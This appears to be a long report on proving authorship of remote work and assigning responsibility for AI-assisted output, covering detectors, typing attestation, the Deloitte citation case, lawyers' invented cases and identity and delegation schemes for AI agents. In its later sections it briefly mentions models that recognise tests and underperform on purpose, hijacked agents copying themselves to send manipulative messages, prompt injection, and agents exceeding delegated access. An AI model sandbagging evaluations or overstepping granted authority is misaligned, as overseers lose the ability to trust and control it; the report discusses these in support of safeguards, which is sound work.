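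Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, tested seven methods of judging whether two texts have the same author. They used more than 150,000 pairs of German stories, reviews and forum posts from a fan fiction website, dating from 2004 to 2025. Half of the pairs had a single author. They scored the methods with F1, which combines how many of the same-author pairs a method finds with how often it is right when it reports a match. A perfect method scores 1, but one that reports a match every time still scores 0.67 on these pairs.

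The best programs had F1 scores of 0.89 on pairs of reviews, 0.80 on stories and 0.78 on forum posts. If a program scoring 0.89 makes false matches and misses true ones equally often, it is wrong about 11% of the time, and would cast doubt on about 11 of 100 honest pieces of work checked against old samples. This is a rough estimate, because F1 does not separate the two kinds of error.

A language model trained on stories or forum posts scored about 0.2 lower when it had to judge reviews, though training on a mixture of all three kinds recovered much of the loss. The passage of time lowered the score more. It was 0.90 for reviews less than a year apart and 0.69 for reviews nine to ten years apart, barely above the score of the useless program. A large part of the fall came after the first year. An employer that compared this month's report with an application letter from 2021 would face both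 problems, because the two texts differ in kind and were written years apart.

Kiefer and colleagues found no consistent drop for texts from 2023 to 2025, when AI writing tools were common. This is weak reassurance, since they didn't know which texts involved AI, and many fan fiction writers dislike AI. They also cite earlier work suggesting that AI help makes different people's writing more alike. An impostor and the person they replaced might then match just because both used the same chatbot.

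How well code reveals its author depends heavily on where the code comes from. *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education* (Horváth, 2026) compared programming contests with university courses. On one set of contest entries, software ranked the right author first about 94% of the time, partly because contestants reuse their own templates. On coursework, where everyone solves the same assignment from the same starting files, it did so 9% of the time.

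Company code is probably closer to coursework, since colleagues share templates and naming rules. Many companies also automatically reformat everyone's code to one standard, and *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026) notes that such reformatting weakens style matching.

Horváth improved the coursework results by adding the record of when students had saved changes and how large the changes were. The share of correct first choices rose to 23%. The software ranked a genuine claim of authorship above a false one 75% of the time, up from 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. Horváth regards this as a way to help instructors decide what to look into, not as proof of authorship.

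### A proof that somebody was typing

*Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (Condrey, 2026) describes software that runs on the writer's own computer and collects evidence of authorship during writing. It ignores the style of the finished text.

1. Every 30 seconds it makes a checkpoint. This contains measurements of the typing, such as how irregular the gaps between keystrokes are, and a hash of the document, which is a short code that changes if any character changes.
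2. Between checkpoints the computer works through a long chain of hashes, calculating each from the one before. Nobody can skip ahead or share the steps among several machines, so faking an hour's session takes real time.
3. A further code, which depends on the latest result in the chain, ties the typing measurements, the document and the chain together. Anyone who alters one of them later has to redo the chain from that point.
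4. The software then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that 12 typing measurements fall within the normal human range, the checkpoints are in order and properly spaced, and the hashes fit together.

Whoever checks the proof learns only whether each checkpoint passes. Condrey wants this secrecy because typing patterns can reveal stress, early Parkinson's disease and the typist's identity.

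The proof covers only two randomly chosen links of the hash chain per checkpoint. Someone who fakes a tenth of the links has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of going undetected at one checkpoint. Over 20 checkpoints, or ten minutes of writing, that chance falls to about 1.5%, and over an hour it is practically zero.

The proofs take little computing time. An Apple M3 computer took 23.4 seconds to produce the proofs for an hour's session, and an older laptop took about 70 seconds. Checking one proof takes 8.2 milliseconds, so checking the 120 checkpoints from an hour's session takes about a second.

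The evidence that it catches forgers is much weaker. Condrey is the sole author and works for Writerslogic, a company in this business. The evaluation used forgers simulated from public typing data, not real people trying to cheat. Even so, simulated forgers who knew the rules passed the basic version nearly every time. With two extra tests, simulated forgers of all kinds still passed 67–74% of individual checkpoints.

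Condrey nevertheless puts a forger's chance of passing a whole session below one in a trillion, which is the chance of passing 96 independent checkpoints at 74% each. Condrey uses 96 checkpoints instead of 120 to allow for some correlation between neighbouring ones, but measured that correlation in honest writers' typing. A forger's program that fools the test at 10:00 will probably fool it again at 10:30. If all the checkpoints passed or failed together, the forger would pass the whole session 74% of the time.

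The same multiplication works against honest people. On Condrey's assumptions, someone whose typing is typical on every measure passes the 12 range tests at about 97% of checkpoints. If a session had to pass all 120 checkpoints, and they were independent, only about 2% of honest hour-long sessions would succeed. A usable system would have to allow some failures, which makes forgery easier. Condrey also warns that older people, people with motor impairments and those who write in non-Latin scripts are more likely to fall outside the normal range.

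Someone who retypes a chatbot's answer will pass the typing tests, since a person is typing. To catch this, Condrey looks for signs of composition. In one set of academic writing, the revision ratio was 0.23 when people were composing and 0.02 when they were copying. A test based on revisions wrongly rejected 4.1% of genuine writers and accepted 6.3% of retypers. The test has to reveal some statistics about the edits, which slightly reduces privacy. It could also flag an honest person typing up handwritten notes, and it would presumably miss a copyist who made a few deliberate corrections. Condrey has no solution for someone who writes some passages and pastes others from AI.

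The proof shows only that some human typed, so the secret contractor would pass easily. Condrey designed the system so that nobody can tell whether two sessions came from the same writer. This protects privacy, but it means a different person could type each day without the employer noticing. A digital signature would show only that somebody held the employee's key, which is no better evidence of who typed than a login.

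### A record for a person to judge

Zhu and colleagues take the opposite approach with Humanly and show the reader much more. Whoever sets the task chooses the rules, including whether pasting is allowed and what, if anything, the writer may use AI for. The writer works in Humanly's editor, which includes any permitted AI assistant. The platform records typing, deletions, pastes, AI requests and each time the writer leaves the page.

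At the end it issues a certificate with the rules that applied, a replay of the writing, and how much of the text the writer typed, pasted or took from AI. A digital signature shows whether anyone has changed the main entries. A reader could use the certificate to tell apart the four histories in the table above, as long as everything happened inside the editor. Such a record helps because a scan of the finished text can misjudge where it came from. In a manual check, the scanner of GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, rated a text as human although the company's own writing assistant had generated it.

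Humanly can also estimate whether an AI agent is operating the keyboard. In one test, it flagged 17 of 20 sessions by an OpenAI agent and none of the 17 sessions by people. With so few human sessions, the true rate of false accusations could still be as high as about 16%. The test also used only one short writing task and one kind of agent.

In a survey of 30 certificate readers and 30 writers, the readers rated the system higher than the writers did, and some writers were uneasy about the detailed recording. Zhu and colleagues warn against treating a certificate as a verdict. A writer can copy AI text from a phone, and the record of leaving the page doesn't show whether they opened a chatbot or a dictionary. A person who drafts on paper or in another program will also have a strange-looking history.

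### What could fairly count against an employee

An accused employee needs something specific to answer, and an AI detector has no original passage to show, as a plagiarism checker does. Leading language models do explain their verdicts, but they do so by listing stylistic habits, and an employee can hardly disprove a claim that their sentences are too balanced. Desai and colleagues also found that the models' explanations varied more in which clue was decisive than in the clues themselves.

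| Evidence | Did AI write it? | Did this employee write it? | Fair use against the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI-text detectors | Strong for wholly AI text, weaker for mixtures | Nothing, if it finds human writing | A reason to ask questions |
| Code detector, by line | Weak | Nothing | None |
| Style comparison | Little | Weak, and weaker with time | At most a reason to ask questions |
| Process attestation | Some evidence that a person typed | Nothing | None, though a pass might help a writer |
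| Writing or code history | Good for what happened inside the program | Little | Can contradict a specific statement |
| Conversation about the work | Little | Some evidence of understanding | Can support a finding about competence |

A detector's flag can justify a conversation if the employer checks everyone's work in the same way and remembers that most flags will be wrong where cheating is rare. A document's edit history can justify more, provided the employee knew beforehand that it was being recorded. If someone says they drafted a report over three days and the history shows 2,000 words pasted in at once, the employer can ask them to explain that specific contradiction. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a draft written in another program, which the employee should be able to produce.

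The conversation should stay close to the work. Horváth suggests that a code history can prompt questions about how the author divided the problem and tested the solution. A manager could also ask where a figure came from, or ask for a small change on the spot. Honest authors forget details and some people freeze when questioned, so it is fairer to ask within a few days, let the employee open their files and notes, and accept written answers from those who find them easier. Managers rarely know how much an honest author forgets, so it would also help to ask the same questions of colleagues whose work nobody doubts.

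Such a conversation still won't establish who wrote the report, because a worker who has studied a contractor's work can pass it. To discipline an employee for hidden AI use, an employer would reasonably need a rule the employee knew about, a specific false statement, and a record or admission that contradicts the statement. If the evidence shows only that the employee can't explain or correct the report, the employer can treat that as poor performance, which doesn't require proving who or what wrote it.

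## Who answers for work that AI helped to do

An employer may not need to prove who wrote a report as long as somebody answers for it. Clients have long accepted this in audits, where the partner who signs is responsible for the work but has usually done little of the arithmetic.

People use "responsible" to mean several things, though, and AI makes it more common for these to apply to different people. Someone causes an error if it would not have happened without them. They are at fault if they took less care than others could reasonably expect. They are legally liable if the law makes them pay or punishes them, which it can do even when they were not at fault. Being answerable, the fifth claim, differs from all three because it also requires someone to explain the work and vouch for it.

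### A report with invented sources

In July 2025 the Australian branch of the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte finished a 237-page report for the government on the computer system that automates welfare penalties. Fortune (2025) reported that Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at Sydney University, told the press it was "full of fabricated references". Letters that the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released list some of them. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages, and she confirmed that neither existed. It also cited a real article by Terry Carney under a title Carney never gave it.

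Deloitte explained in a letter released by the Australian Department of Finance (2025) that, near the end of the project, staff gave AI tools the list of sources and the draft citations and asked for complete, correctly formatted citations. The tools were ChatGPT and Deloitte's own MyAssist, which runs on OpenAI models. A language model asked to complete a citation will often fill in missing details with something plausible, whether or not it has the facts. Staff also had AI shorten a summary of a court case, and the published summary contained errors too. People reviewed the output before publication but corrected only some of the mistakes.

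| Party | Helped cause the invented sources | At fault | Legally liable to the client | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who used the tools | Yes | Probably, since Deloitte had trained them to check AI output against sources | No, since the contract was with the firm | For what they asked the tools to do |
| Reviewers | Yes, by letting the errors through | Depends on how much time they had | No, for the same reason | For the check |
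| Deloitte | Yes, through its tools and procedures | Yes, by its own account | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes, through its models | Open | No sign of it in the released letters | No |

Deloitte paid because the contract was with the firm, regardless of which employees had been careless. According to CFO Dive, it refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, or roughly 22%. The employment department had demanded the money partly because Deloitte acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

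Deloitte's accounts of who was at fault don't quite agree. In September it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output as its policies required but had missed some errors, which would put the fault on the reviewers or on a weak procedure. In an October letter to the department (Deloitte, 2025), the firm's Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Gorton could accept the consequences on the firm's behalf, but only the people who used the tools could explain how a nonexistent book got into a footnote.

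### Signing instead of proving

A buyer loses nothing by not knowing who or what made the work if the person who signs it can judge it, suffers when it is bad, and is selling to a buyer who only wants good work. Some people conclude from cases like this that proof of authorship is unnecessary. The argument is strong for the worker in the test cases who uses AI heavily, checks everything and signs it, but it needs all three conditions to hold, and each fails in fairly ordinary situations.

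The signer can't judge work that is too large to check. Suppose a report has 200 sources, four of them invented, and each takes ten minutes to check properly. Checking them all takes about 33 hours. Checking a random sample takes less time and can still work, because a signer who finds one invented source will check the rest.

| Sources checked | Time | Chance of finding at least one of four invented sources |
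|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 hours | 35% |
| 50 | 8 hours | 69% |
| 100 | 17 hours | 94% |
| 200 | 33 hours | 100% |

If only one of the 200 sources is invented, checking 50 finds it a quarter of the time. Sampling also works only for errors that a checker would recognise on sight. Carney's article exists, so someone who looked only for the journal and page would have found it. But the journalist who questioned Deloitte said the firm had used the article to support a point about software design, when its subject was the conditions attached to welfare payments. A checker would have to read the article to find that kind of mistake. Even after Deloitte's second review, which its chief risk officer directed, the report was corrected again in February 2026, according to the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

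A signer who uses a false identity, like the worker with the stolen name in the test cases, escapes penalties. Penalties are also of little use against a freelancer who can open a new account, or whose mistake costs the client far more than the freelancer owns. An employer that relies on signatures instead of proof of authorship therefore needs better proof of identity than before.

Buyers often care about more than results. An accountant who pastes a company's unpublished profits into a personal chatbot account may produce a perfect report, but the company has lost control of figures that could move its share price, and signing the report doesn't change that. In the Deloitte case, the material was a court case and a list of publications, so little of it can have been secret. Even so, the department had approved one AI system, in its own cloud account, only for analysing computer code. Deloitte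 used AI for something else, and the department complained that nobody had told it AI was behind the errors.

An employer can also have the signer declare which tools received its data. This is sensible, but the declaration describes how the worker did the job, so it needs the kind of evidence that the signature was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The Linux kernel's rules

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and on Android phones, includes code from thousands of contributors. Each contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify, under a short statement called the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's documentation, forbids AI agents to add this line because "only humans can legally certify" the statement. The person who submits the code must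 review all the AI-generated parts, make sure they comply with the licence, sign, and take full responsibility.

It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the Linux kernel's rules on AI code to a 2025 meeting of its maintainers, the people who decide which code goes in. Sasha Levin, who wanted a written consensus, promised to draft one but did not commit to enforcing it. Contributors should add an "Assisted-by" line that names the agent and the model version, in the format set out in the Linux kernel documentation. Maintainers can't reliably tell when someone leaves the line out, but this matters less than it would elsewhere because the contributor answers for the code either way.

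The project requires more than a signature. Someone who uses AI to find a bug must try to reproduce it, write a fix and test it, and must state plainly anything they could not do. The assistant must never send a report itself. The project made these rules because maintainers were losing time to unverified reports, many of them wrong. A person who signs a bad report loses almost nothing, but a maintainer may lose an afternoon, and penalizing the signer doesn't recover that time.

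### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Courts have much stronger penalties. A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have support. The best-known breach is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim against an airline, in which two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and sent in copies that ChatGPT had also made up. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 jointly, so any one of them could owe the whole sum. The lawyers also had to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. The judge punished them for failing to check the citations and then refusing to back down, not for using ChatGPT.

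Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches law in Paris, keeps that database of court decisions about invented material. It held about 712 cases at the end of 2025 (*AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, Bloomberg Government, 2025) and 2,334 on 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). In Britain, Lee had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

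The problem may be easing. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Some of this fall could be due to delays in finding cases. These 1,390 cases and the 712 make 2,102, which is more than 200 below the total, so the rest are probably older cases that Charlotin found later. Recent quarters will presumably grow in the same way. Charlotin mostly credits better AI for the decline, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. The database leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed, and some of its cases involve people who represented themselves and had no licence to lose.

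If the fall is due to better models rather than penalties, lawyers may be checking no more carefully than before. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) describes a growing number of polished filings in which every case is real but no lawyer seems to have thought about the argument. Bryan Garner, a writer on legal language, distinguishes carelessness, which suggests haste, from handing one's judgement over to a machine. Judges can easily punish a lawyer for citing an invented case because they can look the case up, but they will find it much harder to show that a lawyer signed an argument without considering it.

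Courts also seem to give some credit to people who take responsibility for a mistake. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a Delaware decision that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with AI-invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them, but none on the third, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

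### What code reviewers want from a human

Software teams already rely heavily on one person vouching for another's work, because a colleague usually reviews each code change before it goes in. In October 2026, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries how they do this. Each answered matching questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI, so the study could compare the same person's answers about both. Nearly four in five had reviewed at least ten AI-written changes.

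About 65% of them had less initial trust in AI-written code than in human code, and 11% had more. When deciding whether to trust a human change, 78% considered the author's track record. For an AI-written change, 58% considered the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI, and 32% considered the AI tool's reputation.

| Reviewers' answers | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
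| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Would approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Would approve once they have reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block a change if they could not verify part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would stop reviewing because it is unclear who owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| Want a statement that someone can explain and maintain the change | 16.3% | 33.9% |

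When checking AI-written code, reviewers ran or inspected tests more often but accepted them less often as sufficient grounds for approval. This makes sense because the AI may have written the tests too and built the same mistake into both. About as many respondents wanted a named person responsible for maintenance on an AI-written change (13%) as on a human-written one (14%). They were much keener on a statement from someone who could explain the change, so a name alone evidently does not reassure them.

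These are answers to a questionnaire, and asking people to compare human and AI code side by side may encourage them to report a difference. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment with 385 developers in which labelling code as AI-written had no detectable effect on whether they accepted it. Reviewers at Microsoft likewise rated labelled code the same as unlabelled code. The developers in the experiment were more likely to accept an incorrect change when the code was more complex. Other research that Rahman and colleagues cite finds that many changes written by AI agents get no human review at all. Reviewers probably do want somebody who can explain the code, but it is doubtful that they insist on this when they are busy.

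### Taking the blame without the control

An employer can also abuse signatures by choosing the AI system, setting the deadline and having a worker sign whatever comes out, so that there is a person to blame when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

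One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but they had to take over at the worst moment, and the automation had left them little practice at flying by hand at that altitude. A worker who gets a 200-source report at nine in the morning and has to sign it by five, with time to check about 50 of the sources, is in a milder version of the same position.

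The usual reply is that this is an argument against unfair terms, and that an employer can match responsibility to control, time and pay. The worker in the example would sign a statement that they had checked 50 sources chosen at random, and the employer would answer for publishing the other 150 unchecked. Someone who answers for the whole report would get the 33 hours, the right to delay it, and more money for the risk, as an audit partner does. On this view, the kernel's demand for full responsibility is fair because contributors mostly choose whether to use AI and when to submit. The same demand would be much less fair at the firm that ordered its developers to double their output with AI, unless it also gave them enough time to read the code.

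Matching works well in theory, but the employer normally writes the terms, and a junior employee who refuses to sign may soon lose the job. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes an American court that ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 personally over inaccurate quotations but did not penalize the lawyer's firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. That seems fair in this case, because the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and had "corrected" the filing by deleting the quotation marks and leaving the inaccurate account in place. But if courts generally spare firms that have a policy and a training course, firms will have an easy way to shift the blame to a trainee with an impossible deadline.

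Matching can also leave a client uncompensated if everyone involved had too little control to be at fault. The law commonly deals with this by making employers pay for mistakes their staff make at work, even if the employer was not careless. The firm can then decide internally who was at fault. This is roughly what happened at Deloitte. The firm repaid the client, and Gorton promised action under its internal policies.

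### When the employer is liable for a worker's lie

US sanctions law takes liability without fault much further, and can penalise an employer that was deceived. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces sanctions, can impose civil penalties for a prohibited payment even if the payer did not know it was prohibited. Lawyers call this strict liability. A company may therefore break the law by paying a North Korean programmer who works under a stolen American name. Fisher Phillips, a US employment law firm, notes that criminal liability, by contrast, requires intent or a wilful violation.

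OFAC has fined a company for buying North Korean work, but that company was not deceived. Mondo, an Italian animation business, used American banks to pay a studio it knew was in North Korea. McGuireWoods (2024) reports that Mondo paid $538,000, about 8% of the $6.6 million maximum penalty. OFAC's announcement did not indicate whether Mondo knew that the payments broke American law, but the company was liable either way.

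When deciding how to respond, OFAC considers whether the conduct was wilful or reckless, whether managers were involved, and whether the company had reason to know about it. According to an article on JD Supra, the possible outcomes are no action, a cautionary letter, a fine or a referral to prosecutors. Fisher Phillips adds that reporting the matter to law enforcement and cooperating can count in the company's favour.

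So far, American authorities have mostly treated deceived employers as victims. According to Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026), the Justice Department had charged more than 40 people over these schemes by June 2026, while giving companies public warnings. In October the Treasury Department sanctioned ten people and one organisation for their part in schemes that it said "defraud U.S. businesses". Greig (2026) reports in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* that they included two Russians accused of laundering millions of dollars of the workers' pay.

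This leniency makes practical sense. A company that expected a fine for admitting it had paid a North Korean worker would probably dismiss the worker quietly, and investigators would lose the laptop and the payment records. But if companies faced no risk, those happy with the work would have little reason to check who was doing it. Strict liability with light enforcement gives them some reason both to check and to report.

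Employers have no right to leniency, though, and the authorities can choose not to grant it. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Announces Major Enforcement Actions Targeting North Korean Remote IT Worker Schemes* (2025) warns that American companies that help the schemes, even unknowingly, will face heightened scrutiny. Each public warning also makes it harder for a company to plead ignorance. Holland & Knight (2026) describes the schemes as a top enforcement priority and points to the July alert about them. A company that hired such a worker in 2021 could plausibly say it had never heard of the problem. One that did so in late 2026 would be in a better position if it could show what checks it made at hiring and that it reported the worker as soon as it found out.

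## Putting the same questions to AI agents

An employee's name in a login record shows only that somebody or something used that employee's account. That is how a programmer in Shenyang was able to work on an American government contract under the name of a nail salon worker, and an AI agent can work under an employee's name just as easily. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about the security of AI agents, warns that people commonly share their passwords with agents or run agents inside their own accounts on a laptop. If the agent then deletes a customer database, the log records the deletion under the employee's name.

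If an agent deletes files by mistake, the employee can't prove that the agent did it, and an employee who deleted them on purpose can blame the agent. The company also can't block the agent without blocking the employee.

The alternative is to give the agent its own identity and a named owner. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, recommends access passes that name both the person who granted the authority and the agent that used it. The log would then show which agent deleted the database and which employee it was acting for. The company could also give the agent narrower access than the employee has, and cancel that access without changing the employee's.

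This removes the innocent reason for sharing a password with an agent, provided the official route is at least as easy. It doesn't catch an employee who wants to hide an agent, since they can still give it their password.

### The five claims, asked of an agent

| Claim | Question about a remote worker | Question about an AI agent | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Is this the person we hired? | Which model, version and instance is this, and who operates it? | A signed ID linked to an owner |
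| Personal performance | Did that person do the work? | Did the agent really do the task? | The files themselves and a log of its actions |
| Exclusivity | Are the paid hours ours alone? | Does it serve one party here and keep that party's data apart? | Separate access for each client |
| Competence | Does the worker have the skill? | Does this version, with these tools, pass tests that resemble the job? | Repeated tests |
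| Answerability | Will the worker explain it and bear the consequences? | Which person or firm will? | A named owner and a contract |

A model's name does little to identify an AI agent, because a popular model may be running in millions of conversations at once. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying each instance, which is roughly one user's chat session with one system. Instances of the same model can behave differently because users give them different instructions or because an attacker has hijacked one. Similarly, a Boeing 747's maintenance history can be found from its tail number but not from its model name alone.

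In this scheme, an agent's ID holds a unique identifier and other information a stranger might need, such as test results, past incidents, and which other agent started it. If an agent launches 200 copies of itself to send manipulative messages, investigators can use the IDs to trace the copies back to the original.

Somebody could alter an ID in transit, invent one in a real company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent, much as a worker might use someone else's passport. Encryption and digital signatures help with the first two, but preventing the third requires a secure link between the ID and what the agent sends. The recipient also has to trust whoever issued the ID. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that thieves can steal IDs and that attackers could use them to pick out particular agents and their users. Chan and colleagues recommended limited trials, mainly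 for agents that spend money or contact people, and wanted services to stay open to agents without IDs.

Exclusivity changes the most. An agent can work for a thousand clients without giving any of them fewer hours, so the remaining worry is that it may serve competitors, like the engineer who writes pricing software for two rival shops. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, suggest giving an assistant separate credentials for work and private life. A service could then refuse to let it fill in a personal form with information from a company document. An agent shared by a team is harder to handle. If it answers an intern's question using pay records that only the manager may read, it has leaked them. According to South and colleagues, no popular protocol supports agents shared by people with different permissions.

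To check competence, an employer can give an agent the same test a hundred times, which it can't do with a person. Even so, an agent that makes no mistakes in 100 test purchases could still have a true error rate of almost 3%, or about 30 errors in 1,000 real purchases. The result also applies only to the version and tools tested, and a supplier may update the model overnight. Some models can also recognise a test. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, cites experiments in which models behaved differently when evaluated or deliberately underperformed. The most useful tests therefore resemble ordinary work.

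Test results also need to reach the people who rely on the agent. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it every record, including a specialist's video that the agent cannot process. The agent bases a diagnosis on the text alone and adds a routine caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the agent had presented an ID that listed its limits, the portal could have asked for a person to watch the video.

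An agent can't be answerable for what it does. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to the person responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. In its example, a user, Alice, allows an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times and can cancel the permission early if the agent misbehaves. Alice owns the agent throughout, so she remains responsible for the trades it made, even after the permission ends.

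### How to lend authority to an agent

Most people have already delegated authority to software, for example by letting a calendar app read their flight bookings. The usual standard for this is OAuth, which lets one service use another on a person's behalf without receiving their password. South and colleagues extend it to agents in four steps.

1. The employee logs in to an identity service that the other parties trust.
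2. The employee registers the agent there, so that others can look it up.
3. The employee signs a delegation token, a small digital pass that refers to the identities of both the employee and the agent. It sets out what the agent may do and when the permission ends.
4. The agent presents the pass to a shop or database, which checks it before allowing anything.

The limits need to be in a form that ordinary software can enforce. Telling the agent not to touch sensitive data isn't enough, because the agent may classify data differently from the employee, and an attacker can hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads (prompt injection). South and colleagues suggest letting people write the limit in plain language, having AI turn it into an exact list of permitted folders, and having the person check the list. If the accounts folder isn't on the list, the system refuses to open it,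 even if an attacker has tricked the agent.

Agents increasingly pass part of a job to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should pass on only the authority the smaller task needs, so that a hijacked sub-agent can't do much harm. They would also limit what authority each agent can grant, since an agent that can do a task may not be a good judge of who else can be trusted with it.

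### A refused purchase

Suppose a manager lets an employee spend $5,000 on software during one week. The employee lets a purchasing agent spend $1,000 of this during one day, and the agent lets a sub-agent spend $200 of that on a drawing program. The sub-agent finds one for $600 and tries to buy it.

| Time | Who acts | On whose authority | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Manager | The company | Grants the employee $5,000 for a week | Accepted |
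| Tuesday 10:00 | Employee | Manager | Grants the purchasing agent $1,000 for a day | Accepted, within $5,000 and the week |
| Tuesday 10:20 | Purchasing agent | Employee | Grants the sub-agent $200 until 18:00 | Accepted, within $1,000 and the day |
| Tuesday 11:05 | Sub-agent | Purchasing agent | Tries to spend $600 | Refused, over $200 |
| Tuesday 11:06 | Purchasing agent | Employee | Asks the employee to approve the $600 | Waiting |

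If all of them had used the employee's login, the payment system would have compared $600 with $5,000 and approved the purchase, and the log would have shown an ordinary purchase by the employee. The system can refuse the purchase because it checks the narrowest limit in the chain. It doesn't need to determine whether the program was a sensible choice or whether a fraudulent website had misled the sub-agent.

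The purchasing agent could have covered the $600 from its own $1,000, but the company decides whether to allow that. In this version the agent has to ask, because it is reasonable to involve a person when a sub-agent requests three times its allowance.

The limits on each pass don't prevent all overspending. The purchasing agent could start six sub-agents with $200 each, and although every grant is under $1,000, they total $1,200. Somebody has to keep a running total, and a central server that issues every pass can do this, but each new grant then has to wait for the server. South also describes passes that an agent can narrow and hand on without contacting anyone. These are faster and suit agents scattered across many companies, but no central server sees each grant as the agent makes it.

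Cancelling permission is harder still. If the employee withdraws the agent's permission at noon, a pass that the sub-agent received at 10:20 may still work. South calls this problem largely unsolved. For now, the practical protection is to set low spending limits and short expiry times. In the example, the company can lose at most $200 through that sub-agent, and only until 18:00. South also suggests limiting the number of actions, because a fast agent can do a lot in an hour.

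If the sub-agent spends $150 on the wrong program, Tomašev and colleagues would pass liability up the chain. Whoever gave the sub-agent its task answers to the party above and can't escape liability by blaming the sub-agent. In long chains, the researchers want points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask a person. An agent has no money to pay for losses, so in practice the firm behind it has to accept the liability.

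### How much of this exists

South judges that current standards work well when one organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses, and a person is present. The gaps appear between companies. *AI Identity* (2026) finds no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain of agents trace the authority back to the person who started the chain. If the sub-agent in the example belonged to an outside shopping service, the record above would probably stop at the third line.

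Agents that use a website by looking at the screen and clicking leave another gap because they bypass the OAuth checks. South says their actions are nearly impossible to tell from the user's. Some companies are working on a way for agents to sign their web traffic, which helps with agents whose operators want to be recognised.

Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, are working on the rest. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a July draft by staff of OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and several security companies, requires that each agent have one unique identifier and that the language model never see the passwords or keys. A click on "allow" in the agent's own window would not count as permission until a separate authorisation server had recorded it. The log would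 have to include at least the agent, the person it acted for, what it asked to do, the decision, the time, and any later cancellation. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue that an audit must also link these entries to what the user originally wanted.

Both documents are drafts, and there are many others. According to the minutes of a June meeting about OAuth (IETF, 2026), one participant had asked Claude to collect recent proposals on agents and delegation because there were too many for one person to read. Claude found 32 from the previous six months, seven of them about how delegation should work.

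NIST is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mostly ask questions, including how to tie an agent's identity to a person's and how to keep logs that nobody can change undetected. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has published a summary of them and is still collecting comments, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for Super Intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). The project will begin with agents that a company runs itself and cover those from untrusted outsiders later. That order makes sense, but it delays work on freelancers' agents, which resemble remote workers more closely.

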